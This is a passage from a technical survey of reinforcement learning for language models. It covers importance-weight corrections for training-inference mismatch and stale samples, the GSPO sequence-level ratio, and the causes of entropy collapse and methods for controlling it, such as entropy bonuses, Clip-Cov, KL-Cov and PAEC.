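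Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, worked out when token weights are good enough. If each ratio is written as 1 + δ, then

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

as long as the products of different δs are negligible. Under this approximation, the gradient with token weights equals the exact one. For 1,000 tokens with δ = 0.0001, the sum gives 1.100 and the product 1.105. With δ = 0.01, the sum gives 11 instead of 21,000. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, then split each ratio into two factors:

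$$\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(a|s)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\times\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

The first factor measures the mismatch between the programs, and the second measures staleness, or how much the policy has changed since it generated the sample. Both factors have to stay close to 1.

They tested this using a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 4,096 mathematics problems. To make the test harder, they generated text in 8-bit precision and trained in BF16. With one gradient step per batch of 1,024 responses, a policy gradient with token weights capped at 5 was stable and scored best. Without the weights, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed.

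### Tokens that take different routes

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the router selects, so the same token may pass through different experts in the two programs.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the result. They write a token's weight as

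$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where p is the training program's probability and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. With ε = 1, the weight is 1.86 for p = 0.5 but only 1.02 for p = 0.99. In a conventional model, ε stayed close to zero. In a mixture-of-experts model it was occasionally very large, and more so when the programs chose different experts in more layers. Using the uncapped weights raised the theoretical bound on the gradient's error to more than 20 times its value without weights. Yu and colleagues therefore cap the weight at 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant, so the cap is stricter for tokens the model is sure of. On three mixture-of-experts models, this gave the best average over five mathematics benchmarks.

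Routing replay removes the disagreement instead of correcting for it. The software stores the experts chosen for each token and forces the model to use them again during training. One version stores the training program's choices under the old policy, and another, rollout routing replay, stores the generation program's choices. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the best version depended on the number of gradient steps per batch:

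| Gradient steps per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Replaying the generation program's choices brought no gain |
| 2 | Replaying the training program's choices worked better |
| 4 or 8 | Replaying the generation program's choices worked better, and the other version became unstable |

Replaying routes takes extra memory and communication. It also biases training, because the model is trained on forced routes but will use its own router once finished. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this bias outweighs the benefit when the policy changes little between sampling and training. Stored routes can also become outdated as the router learns, so *PR2* (2026) predicts how the router will change and uses the predicted routes.

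### GSPO and the dispute over the right unit

The Qwen team had earlier proposed to do without both token ratios and replay. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that a ratio based on one sampled token cannot correct a whole distribution and mostly adds noise. Because the reward belongs to the complete response, they say, the ratio should too. GSPO uses

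$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/|y|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If every token ratio is 1.01, s is 1.01 for a response of any length. GSPO puts s into PPO's clipped objective in place of the token ratio, so it clips entire responses.

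Averaging makes the ratio vary much less, so the limits have to be much tighter. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the ratio reaches the upper limit if one token's probability rises by half and nothing else changes.

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compared GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, taking four gradient steps per batch. After each step, about 10 percent of the experts selected for the same response changed. GRPO needed routing replay to train properly, but GSPO did not. With the same amount of compute, GSPO reached higher training accuracy and better scores on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

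These results leave open whether the response is the right unit. Because GSPO's formula takes a root, s is not the exact importance weight for a response. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weight from GSPO and kept the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is plausible because a weight between 0.9997 and 1.0004 hardly changes a gradient. GSPO's benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out whole responses that have drifted too far. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a shared ratio hides differences between tokens and that the narrow limits can slow learning.

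By December 2025, the Qwen team had returned to token weights and token clipping in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, arguing that these approximate the response-level objective well when the policy being trained is close to the one that generated the samples. The team also found that dividing a response's loss by its length lowered scores, and GSPO's gradient contains the same division.

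### How old can a sample be?

Asynchronous training, which keeps processors from sitting idle until the longest response is finished, also uses out-of-date samples. *AREAL* (Fu et al., 2025) limits the age of samples and reports training up to 2.77 times as fast with equal or better results. *Laminar* (2025) sets no limit, but its responses were typically fewer than three updates old when finished.

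*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) found that even slightly old samples hurt ordinary PPO on 16 video games. PPO tolerated samples about eight iterations old when it computed the importance weights with the policy that had generated the samples and centred the clipping interval on a more recent policy.

For language models, the tolerable age of samples depends on the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics without correcting for staleness, and varied how often the generation program received new weights. The table shows the number of updates after which training collapsed, which was the same for both models.

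| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.0000005 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.0000002 | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 0.0000001 | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Training was stable when the learning rate times the interval was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and it collapsed at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate, which offsets some of the time saved. A lower learning rate can also just postpone the collapse, so a run that is still improving may collapse later. The collapse times are approximate because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when the generation program received new weights. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took twice as long to collapse at the same learning rates.

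Corrections raise the limit on how old samples can be. *GAC* (2026) reports that, with its correction, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on samples 16 updates old averaged 53.7 percent on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8 percent for fresh samples. Two other corrections scored 4 to 5 points lower. With samples 32 updates old, GAC remained stable while uncorrected GRPO collapsed. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) limits the total importance weight of each group of responses and proves that training converges at a rate that depends on the delay.

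Researchers disagree about how clipping should change as samples age. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that the usual clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2 discards useful information from very old samples, and that an interval of 0 to 5 restored fast early learning. It traced later training collapses to tokens with negative advantages whose probabilities had already fallen far, much as the DPPO experiments did. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead narrows the interval as samples age, to protect the later stages of training.

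Another option is to discard old samples. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, found that allowing older samples slowed early learning, most clearly when samples could be up to eight updates old. Responses age partly while they wait in a queue after they are finished. When the queue gets too long, the method discards responses, preferably those that have waited longest or whose text has quite different probabilities under the current policy than under the one that generated it. Age alone would be a poor criterion, because hard problems often need long responses, which are older when they are finished. The method matched synchronous training with 47.1 percent less GPU time, despite discarding responses.

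The best correction also depends on why the samples differ from the policy. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model for 40 steps on an arithmetic game. They generated samples either with 8-bit numbers or with the starting weights throughout. One correction they tested, score centering, subtracts the gradient of the policy's log probability, averaged over the generation program's distribution. This average is zero when samples come from the policy, by the proof for baselines. Otherwise, it can pull the policy towards the generation program or push it away. The table shows test accuracy, which was 46.5 percent when the samples came from the policy.

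| Correction | 8-bit generation | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| TIS | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the errors develop. Rounding errors stayed about the same size during training, so subtracting their average effect was enough. Staleness gets worse because a biased update moves the policy further from the old weights, which makes the next update more biased. But Qi and colleagues saw the numerical mismatch grow before a collapse, and 40 steps may be too few to show this growth. With old weights, even the best correction left accuracy more than 14 points below training on matching samples. Li and colleagues therefore also send new weights to the generation program once a few samples account for too much of the total importance weight, which prevented collapses in a 1.7-billion-parameter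 model.

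## 2025: Entropy collapse returns in reasoning training

When the samples didn't match the policy, entropy often dropped sharply before training collapsed. But entropy can also fall quickly when every sample comes from the current policy. Researchers working on games and robots had run into this problem long before 2025.

### Narrow policies before language models

Mnih and colleagues added an entropy bonus to A3C in 2016 because policies otherwise settled too early on one action. In *PPO-CMA*, Hämäläinen, Babadi and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem in PPO's robot policies. These policies draw each number in an action from a bell curve, so their entropy depends only on the curves' standard deviations, σ. In a simple test with two-number actions, the reward fell with the squared distance from the best action. PPO shrank σ before the curves' centres reached that action, which slowed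 further progress.

Suppose actions are drawn from a one-dimensional bell curve of width σ, and all the better ones lie to the right of its centre. Their spread around their own average is only 0.6σ, so a curve fitted to them is narrower than the old one, even if the best action is much further to the right. Their spread around the old centre is still σ, so PPO-CMA updates the width before it moves the centre. It outperformed PPO overall on nine simulated robot tasks and was less sensitive to its settings. Hämäläinen and colleagues note that an entropy bonus can also counteract the narrowing, but its weight is hard to tune. For PPO's most impressive humanoid results, OpenAI had avoided the problem by lowering σ on a fixed schedule.

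In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) showed that the entropy bonus helps even when the learner doesn't depend on samples, so its benefit isn't only that the policy tries more actions, which is the usual explanation. Their agent started in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another. They computed the policy gradient exactly, yet about 25 percent of random starting policies ended up at the lesser reward. With an entropy bonus that shrank during training, none did. Without the bonus, the objective was almost flat around a nearly deterministic bad policy, and no small change to the parameters improved it. Adding the bonus created many directions of improvement.

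The benefit varied across robot tasks. For the hopper and the walker, policies trained with a larger σ earned two to eight times as much reward as those trained with σ = 0.1, and the best learning rate for σ = 1 was ten times higher. For the half cheetah, the final reward was about the same for every σ. Ahmed and colleagues used only five random seeds per setting, but the difference between tasks is large enough to suggest that the importance of entropy depends on the task.

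### Why RLHF could ignore the problem

RLHF worked on GPT-2 without an entropy bonus, probably because the KL penalty served the same purpose and because RLHF requires less exploration than reasoning training. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) consider RLHF effective for broad qualities such as helpfulness but poorly suited to reasoning, which requires many consistent steps.

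The type of reward probably matters too. A reward model scores similar responses slightly differently, so a narrow policy still gets some signal. A program that checks answers gives them the same score, and GRPO produces no gradient from a group of equal scores. No experiment has separated these explanations, and many recipes for reasoning training dropped the KL penalty and used checkable rewards at the same time.

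### Steep falls early in training

For language models, researchers usually report the average entropy of the next-token distribution over all tokens in the sampled responses. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) defines entropy collapse as a rapid drop in this average. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for training on checkable answers.)

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the drop in entropy in 11 pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models, which came from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, on mathematics or programming without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, an average of 73 percent of the drop in entropy and 76 percent of the improvement in scores came in the first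 200 steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90 percent, so the last two-thirds of training produced less than a tenth of the improvement.

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even faster drop in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model. Its entropy started at about 0.25 nats, fell sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. For a choice between two tokens, 0.25 nats corresponds to probabilities of about 93 and 7 percent. Entropy fell in much the same way with one gradient step per batch as with eight. Clipping has no effect with one step, so it cannot be the only cause of the drop.

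Entropy collapse still occurs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical training problems, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

### A law that relates entropy to scores

Cui and colleagues plotted each model's test score R against its entropy H during training and found that one formula fitted all their runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

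The numbers a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. As entropy falls, the score rises towards a ceiling of b − a, which it reaches at H = 0. With invented values of a = 20 and b = 60, the scores are:

| Entropy (nats) | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.0 |
| 0.25 | 34.3 |
| 0.1 | 37.9 |
| 0 | 40.0 |

A model that has already fallen to 0.1 nats can therefore gain only about two more points, however long it trains.

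The formula's predictions are more convincing evidence than its fit, because the score and the entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, and many smooth curves could connect them. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of Qwen models and predicted the scores for the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for programming. GRPO, leave-one-out and PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps, all produced the same curve on one model. The formula's constants changed smoothly with model size, so researchers could use small models to estimate the ceiling of a larger one in the same family.

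Cui and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to a fundamental limit of reinforcement learning. They caution that the law may not be universal, because studies with other models or with samples from other policies had found different patterns.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must lose entropy to improve in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained the same mathematical Qwen model that Xu and colleagues used, adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. After an initial dip, entropy fluctuated around that level while the AIME 2024 score kept rising, eventually passing that of a run without the bonus. The result is compatible with the fitted curves, which describe training without such intervention, but it shows that the ceiling results from a particular way of training rather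 than from the model itself.

The relationship also varied between tests. The rank correlation between entropy and score would be −1 if scores always rose as entropy fell. Jin and colleagues found −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but between −0.15 and +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks, although the model had trained only on mathematics. When they counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded, the correlations for mathematics were all positive, from 0.13 to 0.59. Higher entropy makes the attempts more varied, which helps when one success is enough.

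Preventing the collapse does not guarantee continued progress either. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that raising PPO's upper clipping limit keeps entropy from collapsing, but that performance still stalls later. It also reports that too much entropy can obscure the training signal with noise.

### Why entropy falls

A language model's last layer gives every token a number called a logit, z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

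$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

A training step changes each logit by a small amount Δz. If all logits rise equally, the probabilities stay the same, so only differences from the average change matter. To first order,

$$\Delta\pi(a) \approx \pi(a)\,\big(\Delta z_a - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta z]\big)$$

The entropy is H = −Σ π log π. Its change is −Σ Δπ log π − Σ Δπ, and the last sum is zero because the probabilities still add up to 1. Inserting the formula for Δπ gives

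$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(\Delta z_a - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta z]\big)\log\pi(a) = -\text{Cov}_\pi\big(\log\pi,\ \Delta z\big)$$

When the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues adapted this result from a derivation by Liu.

Suppose there are two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their log probabilities are −0.105 and −2.303, with an average of −0.325, so the entropy is 0.325 nats. The log probabilities differ from their average by +0.220 and −1.978. Raising the likely token's logit by 0.1 gives an average change of 0.09, from which the two logit changes differ by +0.01 and −0.09. The covariance is

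$$0.9 \times 0.220 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times (-1.978) \times (-0.09) = 0.020$$

Entropy therefore falls by 0.020 nats. Raising the unlikely token's logit by 0.1 instead reverses the signs of the logit differences, and entropy rises by 0.020 nats. With more than two tokens, raising one logit lowers entropy if that token's probability is above e^(−H) and increases entropy if it is below. In this example, e^(−H) is 0.72.

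The policy gradient determines which logits rise. If every token in every state had its own adjustable logit, an average step with learning rate η would change it by

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

If the likely token gets a reward of 1 and the unlikely one gets 0, their advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. Their logits change by +0.09η and −0.09η, and entropy falls by 0.036η. If the rewards are swapped, the logit changes switch signs and entropy rises by 0.036η.

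The policy gradient thus does not inherently favor low entropy. Entropy falls because the tokens to which a pretrained model assigns high probability are usually the better ones. Increases in entropy also tend to be temporary. If training keeps reinforcing an unlikely token, its probability eventually passes 50 percent, and further reinforcement then lowers entropy. Without a KL penalty, this can continue until the policy is deterministic.

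To test the formula, Cui and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters using GRPO without clipping, and treated each whole response as one action. The covariance and the drop in entropy at each step were both large at first and then shrank along similar curves. The covariance stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. Easy problems had higher covariances than hard ones, as one would expect if the model is more often right when it is confident.

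The derivation ignores the fact that all tokens share the same network, so an update that changes one logit also changes others. Still, the results of other token-level studies are consistent with it. Xu and colleagues estimated each token's effect on entropy and found that the total was strongly negative during the first 50 steps, then approached zero. Jin and colleagues found that tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of the collapse.

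### How the two clipping limits affect entropy

Clipping changes this balance because it removes some updates and leaves others. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the upper and lower clipping limits separately in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. The table shows how an update to one sampled token affects entropy and whether clipping is likely to remove that update.

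| Token | Advantage | Effect of the update on entropy | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Positive | Lowers it | Rare |
| Likely | Negative | Raises it | Rare |
| Unlikely | Positive | Raises it | Upper limit often removes the update |
| Unlikely | Negative | Lowers it | Lower limit often removes the update |

Because the limits apply to relative changes, unlikely tokens reach them much sooner than likely ones. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by mostly blocking updates that would increase it, while the lower limit keeps entropy higher by mostly blocking updates that would reduce it.

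This depends on one token having most of the probability in most states. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Park and colleagues found that a single token had at least 90 percent of the probability in 78 percent of states before training and 92 percent after 360 steps. When they started from random parameters, which give all tokens similar probabilities, clipping had no such effect.

To isolate the effect of clipping, the researchers trained models on random rewards. These rewards carry no information about which tokens are better, so without clipping they should not raise or lower entropy on average. But with both clipping limits at their usual values, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Making the upper limit stricter reduced entropy further, while making the lower limit stricter raised it. Including a KL penalty in the loss did not prevent the fall.

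Park and colleagues also ran a more direct test with real rewards. After one gradient step, they copied the model and its optimiser state, then took the next step with neither limit, one of them or both. Adding the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and adding the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. The upper limit's effect was more than twice as large, which fits the fall in entropy under random rewards.

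They also removed each limit for a full training run on mathematics. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over four benchmarks and three runs.

| Limits | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| Upper limit removed | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| Lower limit removed | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper limit barely changed average accuracy but let the model solve more problems at least once. The clearest improvement was on AIME 2024, where the share of problems solved at least once rose from 26 to 38 percent. Some of the other results varied a lot between runs.

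In a similar comparison on a smaller model, entropy was higher without the upper limit but still fell during training. Clipping therefore speeds up the collapse, but learning from real rewards lowers entropy even without clipping.

Jin and colleagues confirmed the directions of both effects. The collapse worsened when they lowered the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72 and became milder when they raised it to 0.88. Raising the upper limit to 1.28, as DAPO does, prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Park and colleagues saw a weaker effect even after removing the upper limit completely, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the training set-up. With more gradient steps per batch, entropy fell faster under the usual limits and rose faster under the higher upper limit.

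### Entropy in a minority of branching tokens

Average entropy hides large differences between tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at more than a million token positions in Qwen3-8B's solutions to AIME problems. At about half of the positions it was below 0.01 nats, so the next token was practically certain. Only 20 percent of positions had an entropy above 0.672 nats, close to the 0.693 nats of an even choice between two tokens.

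The tokens with the highest average entropy were often words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since". The tokens with the lowest tended to be word endings or pieces of code and formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks, because different choices at these tokens lead to different solutions. *Reasoning with Exploration* also links entropy to exploratory reasoning.

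To test the role of these tokens, the team changed the sampling temperature separately for the forks and for all other tokens. Lowering it at the forks hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks worked far better than raising it at the other tokens, where a higher temperature could turn the text into nonsense.

If a robot's policy has the same σ in every state, its entropy is the same at every step, so it has no such division. In a language model, pretraining largely determines which positions have high entropy. After 1,360 steps of reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87 percent of the positions in the top fifth for entropy were the same as in the pretrained model.

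Wang and colleagues then trained three models with DAPO, using gradients from only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table compares this with training on all tokens.

| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
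| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training on only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy did not hurt the smallest model and clearly helped the larger ones. Training on only the other 80 percent gave much worse results, which is partly to be expected, since a token that is already almost certain has a tiny gradient when the model samples it. Tiny gradients do not explain why including those tokens made the larger models worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the low-entropy tokens interfere with exploration, because average entropy stayed higher when training used the top 20 percent than when it used the top 10, 50 or 100 percent.

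Longer reasoning may account for some of the improvement. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model's responses averaged about 12,200 tokens after training on the forks, compared with 9,600 after training on all tokens. The evidence also comes almost entirely from Qwen models. Training on the forks also beat training on all tokens for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but both versions scored so low on AIME that Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing.

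## 2025 to 2026: Attempts to keep entropy up, and whether it helps

An entropy bonus is the standard remedy for a policy that narrows too early in a game or robot task. Researchers who saw entropy collapse in reasoning training also tried it, but it works much less well on text.

### Stray tokens

An entropy bonus rewards any spread of probability, whether or not the additional tokens make sense. Suppose a model is certain of the next token, and a bonus moves 1 percent of the probability evenly onto the 150,000 other tokens in the vocabulary. The entropy rises from zero to

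$$-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{150{,}000} = 0.010 + 0.165 = 0.175 \text{ nats}$$

Moving the same 1 percent to a single sensible alternative would add 0.056 nats, so the bonus rewards nonsense tokens about three times as much. If nonsense tokens get 1 percent of the probability at every position, the chance that a 1,000-token response contains none of them is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. For the 24-token continuations that GPT-2 generated in 2019, the chance would be 79 percent.

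*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about length, noting that an Atari game offers about ten actions and that a player can often recover from a bad one, while a single wrong token can spoil all the reasoning after it. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares text with the hopper, walker and half cheetah tasks, where the policy chooses three to six numbers per step for at most about 1,000 steps. Slightly widening the bell curve for a torque also produces mostly similar torques, so most of the added variety is useful.

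The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because reasoning models can recover from some errors. But length still mattered when Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO. On MATH problems with a limit of 512 tokens, entropy-bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every coefficient lowered it. On the number game Countdown, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points with a 32-token limit. With a 512-token limit, it reduced accuracy by 64 points, nearly all that PPO reached without a bonus.

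### Too little or too much

Three groups tested fixed coefficients on the same mathematical Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Coefficient | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Jin and colleagues | Milder collapse |
| 0.002 | Jin and colleagues | Entropy kept climbing later in training |
| 0.005 | Jiang and colleagues | Entropy exploded by step 40 |
| 0.01 | Xu and colleagues | Entropy and response length surged after about 400 steps |

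A formula from RLHF helps explain why the useful range of entropy coefficients is so narrow. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by e^{r/β}, where r is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. An entropy bonus with coefficient α works the same way, but with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary as the reference. Suppose the right token earns 0.1 more than each of 150,000 others. The others' combined probability is then 150,000 × e^(−0.1/α) times that of the right token. Their share of the total is 0.03 percent when α = 0.005 and 87 percent when α = 0.01.

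Training approaches this optimum gradually, which may be why the explosions took time to appear. Once they begin, they probably reinforce themselves, because if stray tokens make every response to a problem fail, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the entropy bonus is the only term left in the gradient.

The right amount of entropy regularization also depends on the problems. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* that raising the entropy coefficient improved accuracy on a harder dataset and lowered it on an easier one, but at 0.1, accuracy fell suddenly on both. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that models have performed well both with and without an entropy bonus.

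### Coefficients that adjust themselves

One improvement is to adjust the entropy coefficient during training. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to soft actor-critic, a 2018 algorithm for robot control that maximises reward and entropy together. A later version of soft actor-critic adjusts the coefficient automatically.

For language models, Jin and colleagues used a rule from the Skywork-OR1 project to control the entropy bonus. If entropy is below a threshold, the rule switches the bonus on and raises its coefficient by a fixed step for the next update. Otherwise, it switches the bonus off and lowers the coefficient by the same step. PPO's adaptive KL penalty similarly adjusts its coefficient according to the measured KL divergence.

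This prevents both collapse and explosion, but someone still has to choose the threshold. When the threshold was set to the model's entropy before training, 0.37 nats, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for GRPO without an entropy bonus. With a threshold of 0.2 nats, it was 43.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest a target somewhat below the initial entropy, and their method also varies the coefficient with the difficulty of each problem.

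Other methods restrict which tokens count toward the entropy bonus. Huang and colleagues compute entropy over only the two most likely tokens, or over the smallest set that holds 99 percent of the probability. They report that this outperforms PPO, with or without an ordinary entropy bonus, on MATH, Countdown and a preference task. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) combines a reduced set of tokens with an adaptive coefficient for the bonus.

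### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues took a different approach based on their covariance formula for falling entropy. Instead of adding a bonus, they weaken the few updates that should lower entropy most. They give each sampled token the score

$$\big(\log\pi(a|s) - \overline{\log\pi}\big)\,\big(\hat{A} - \overline{A}\big)$$

where the bars mark averages over the batch. Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those with high scores and drops their gradients. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, list its settings as scores between 1 and 5 and 0.02 percent of all tokens, or 200 in a million. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens and penalises their KL divergence from the old policy. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) uses 0.02 percent of tokens here as well, with a penalty coefficient of 1.

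Suppose the average log probability is −0.3, the average advantage is zero, and two of eight responses are correct. A token with 99 percent probability in a correct response scores (−0.01 + 0.3) × 1.73 = 0.50. A token with 1 percent probability in a wrong response scores (−4.61 + 0.3) × (−0.58) = 2.5. Only the second score is high enough for Clip-Cov to act on. Log probabilities cannot exceed zero, so a likely token can hardly ever reach 1 under these conditions. Clip-Cov therefore mainly protects unlikely tokens in wrong responses, much as PPO's lower clipping limit does.

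Cui and colleagues' results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model appear in verl's *Recipe*, part of the documentation for a training library.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 45.8% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 35.6% | 22.3% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 52.2% |

The average gain over GRPO was only 2.0 points with 7 billion parameters. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also had success with Clip-Cov on a search agent. One run had collapsed and two had exploded, and a higher clipping limit alone had not been enough. Clip-Cov then kept entropy between about 0.64 and 0.73.

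Two later tests of the theory seem to disagree, but they obtained the logit changes differently. Jin and colleagues inferred them from the advantages and found only weak correlations between the covariance and the actual change in entropy. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, used the logit changes that had actually occurred between two saved versions of the model, and predicted the direction of the entropy change correctly in 42 of 44 cases. The formula evidently holds, but advantages are a poor guide to how logits will change. Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimiser causes this mismatch by rescaling each parameter's gradient. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov also rely on advantages, so they may often pick the wrong tokens.

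### A bonus for branching tokens

Only a minority of tokens in a response determine the direction of the reasoning. PAEC (position-aware entropy calibration) directs the entropy bonus to the positions of these tokens. At each position, it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a set share of the probability, and computes a score from two numbers. The first is the entropy of the kept tokens divided by the maximum possible for that many tokens. The second measures how close the top two tokens are in probability, and equals 1 for a tie. The score is the first number plus 0.3 times the second. If two tokens are kept and their probabilities are equal, the score is 1.3. If their probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, it is 0.47 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.53.

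Positions above roughly the 80th percentile of a response then get most of the weight in the bonus. In one example, words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Let" received high weights. PAEC also records the weighted entropy at the start of training and adds a penalty if it later falls below a set fraction of that level.

Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen math model with 1.5 billion parameters for 720 steps. The table gives averages over five benchmarks. The majority-vote score uses the most common answer among 8 to 32 attempts.

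| Method | Single attempts | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 31.1% | 37.0% |
| Clip-Cov | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Adaptive coefficient (Zhang and colleagues) | 32.4% | 38.7% |
| PAEC | 32.7% | 41.6% |

PAEC's lead over the adaptive coefficient is negligible for single attempts, and about two-thirds of its majority-vote lead comes from three AIME problems. Removing either the weighting or the penalty lowered the majority-vote score to 38–39 percent, so the design may help. But the evidence that it beats simpler methods is weak.

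### Balancing the updates

On-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO), which Xu and colleagues published in May 2026, adds no bonus either. It estimates how each token's update will change entropy and sorts the tokens into those that raise it and those that lower it. If U is the total estimated increase and D the total decrease, OPEFO multiplies the first group's gradients by 1 + λ and the second group's by 1 − λ, with

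$$\lambda = \frac{D - U}{D + U}$$

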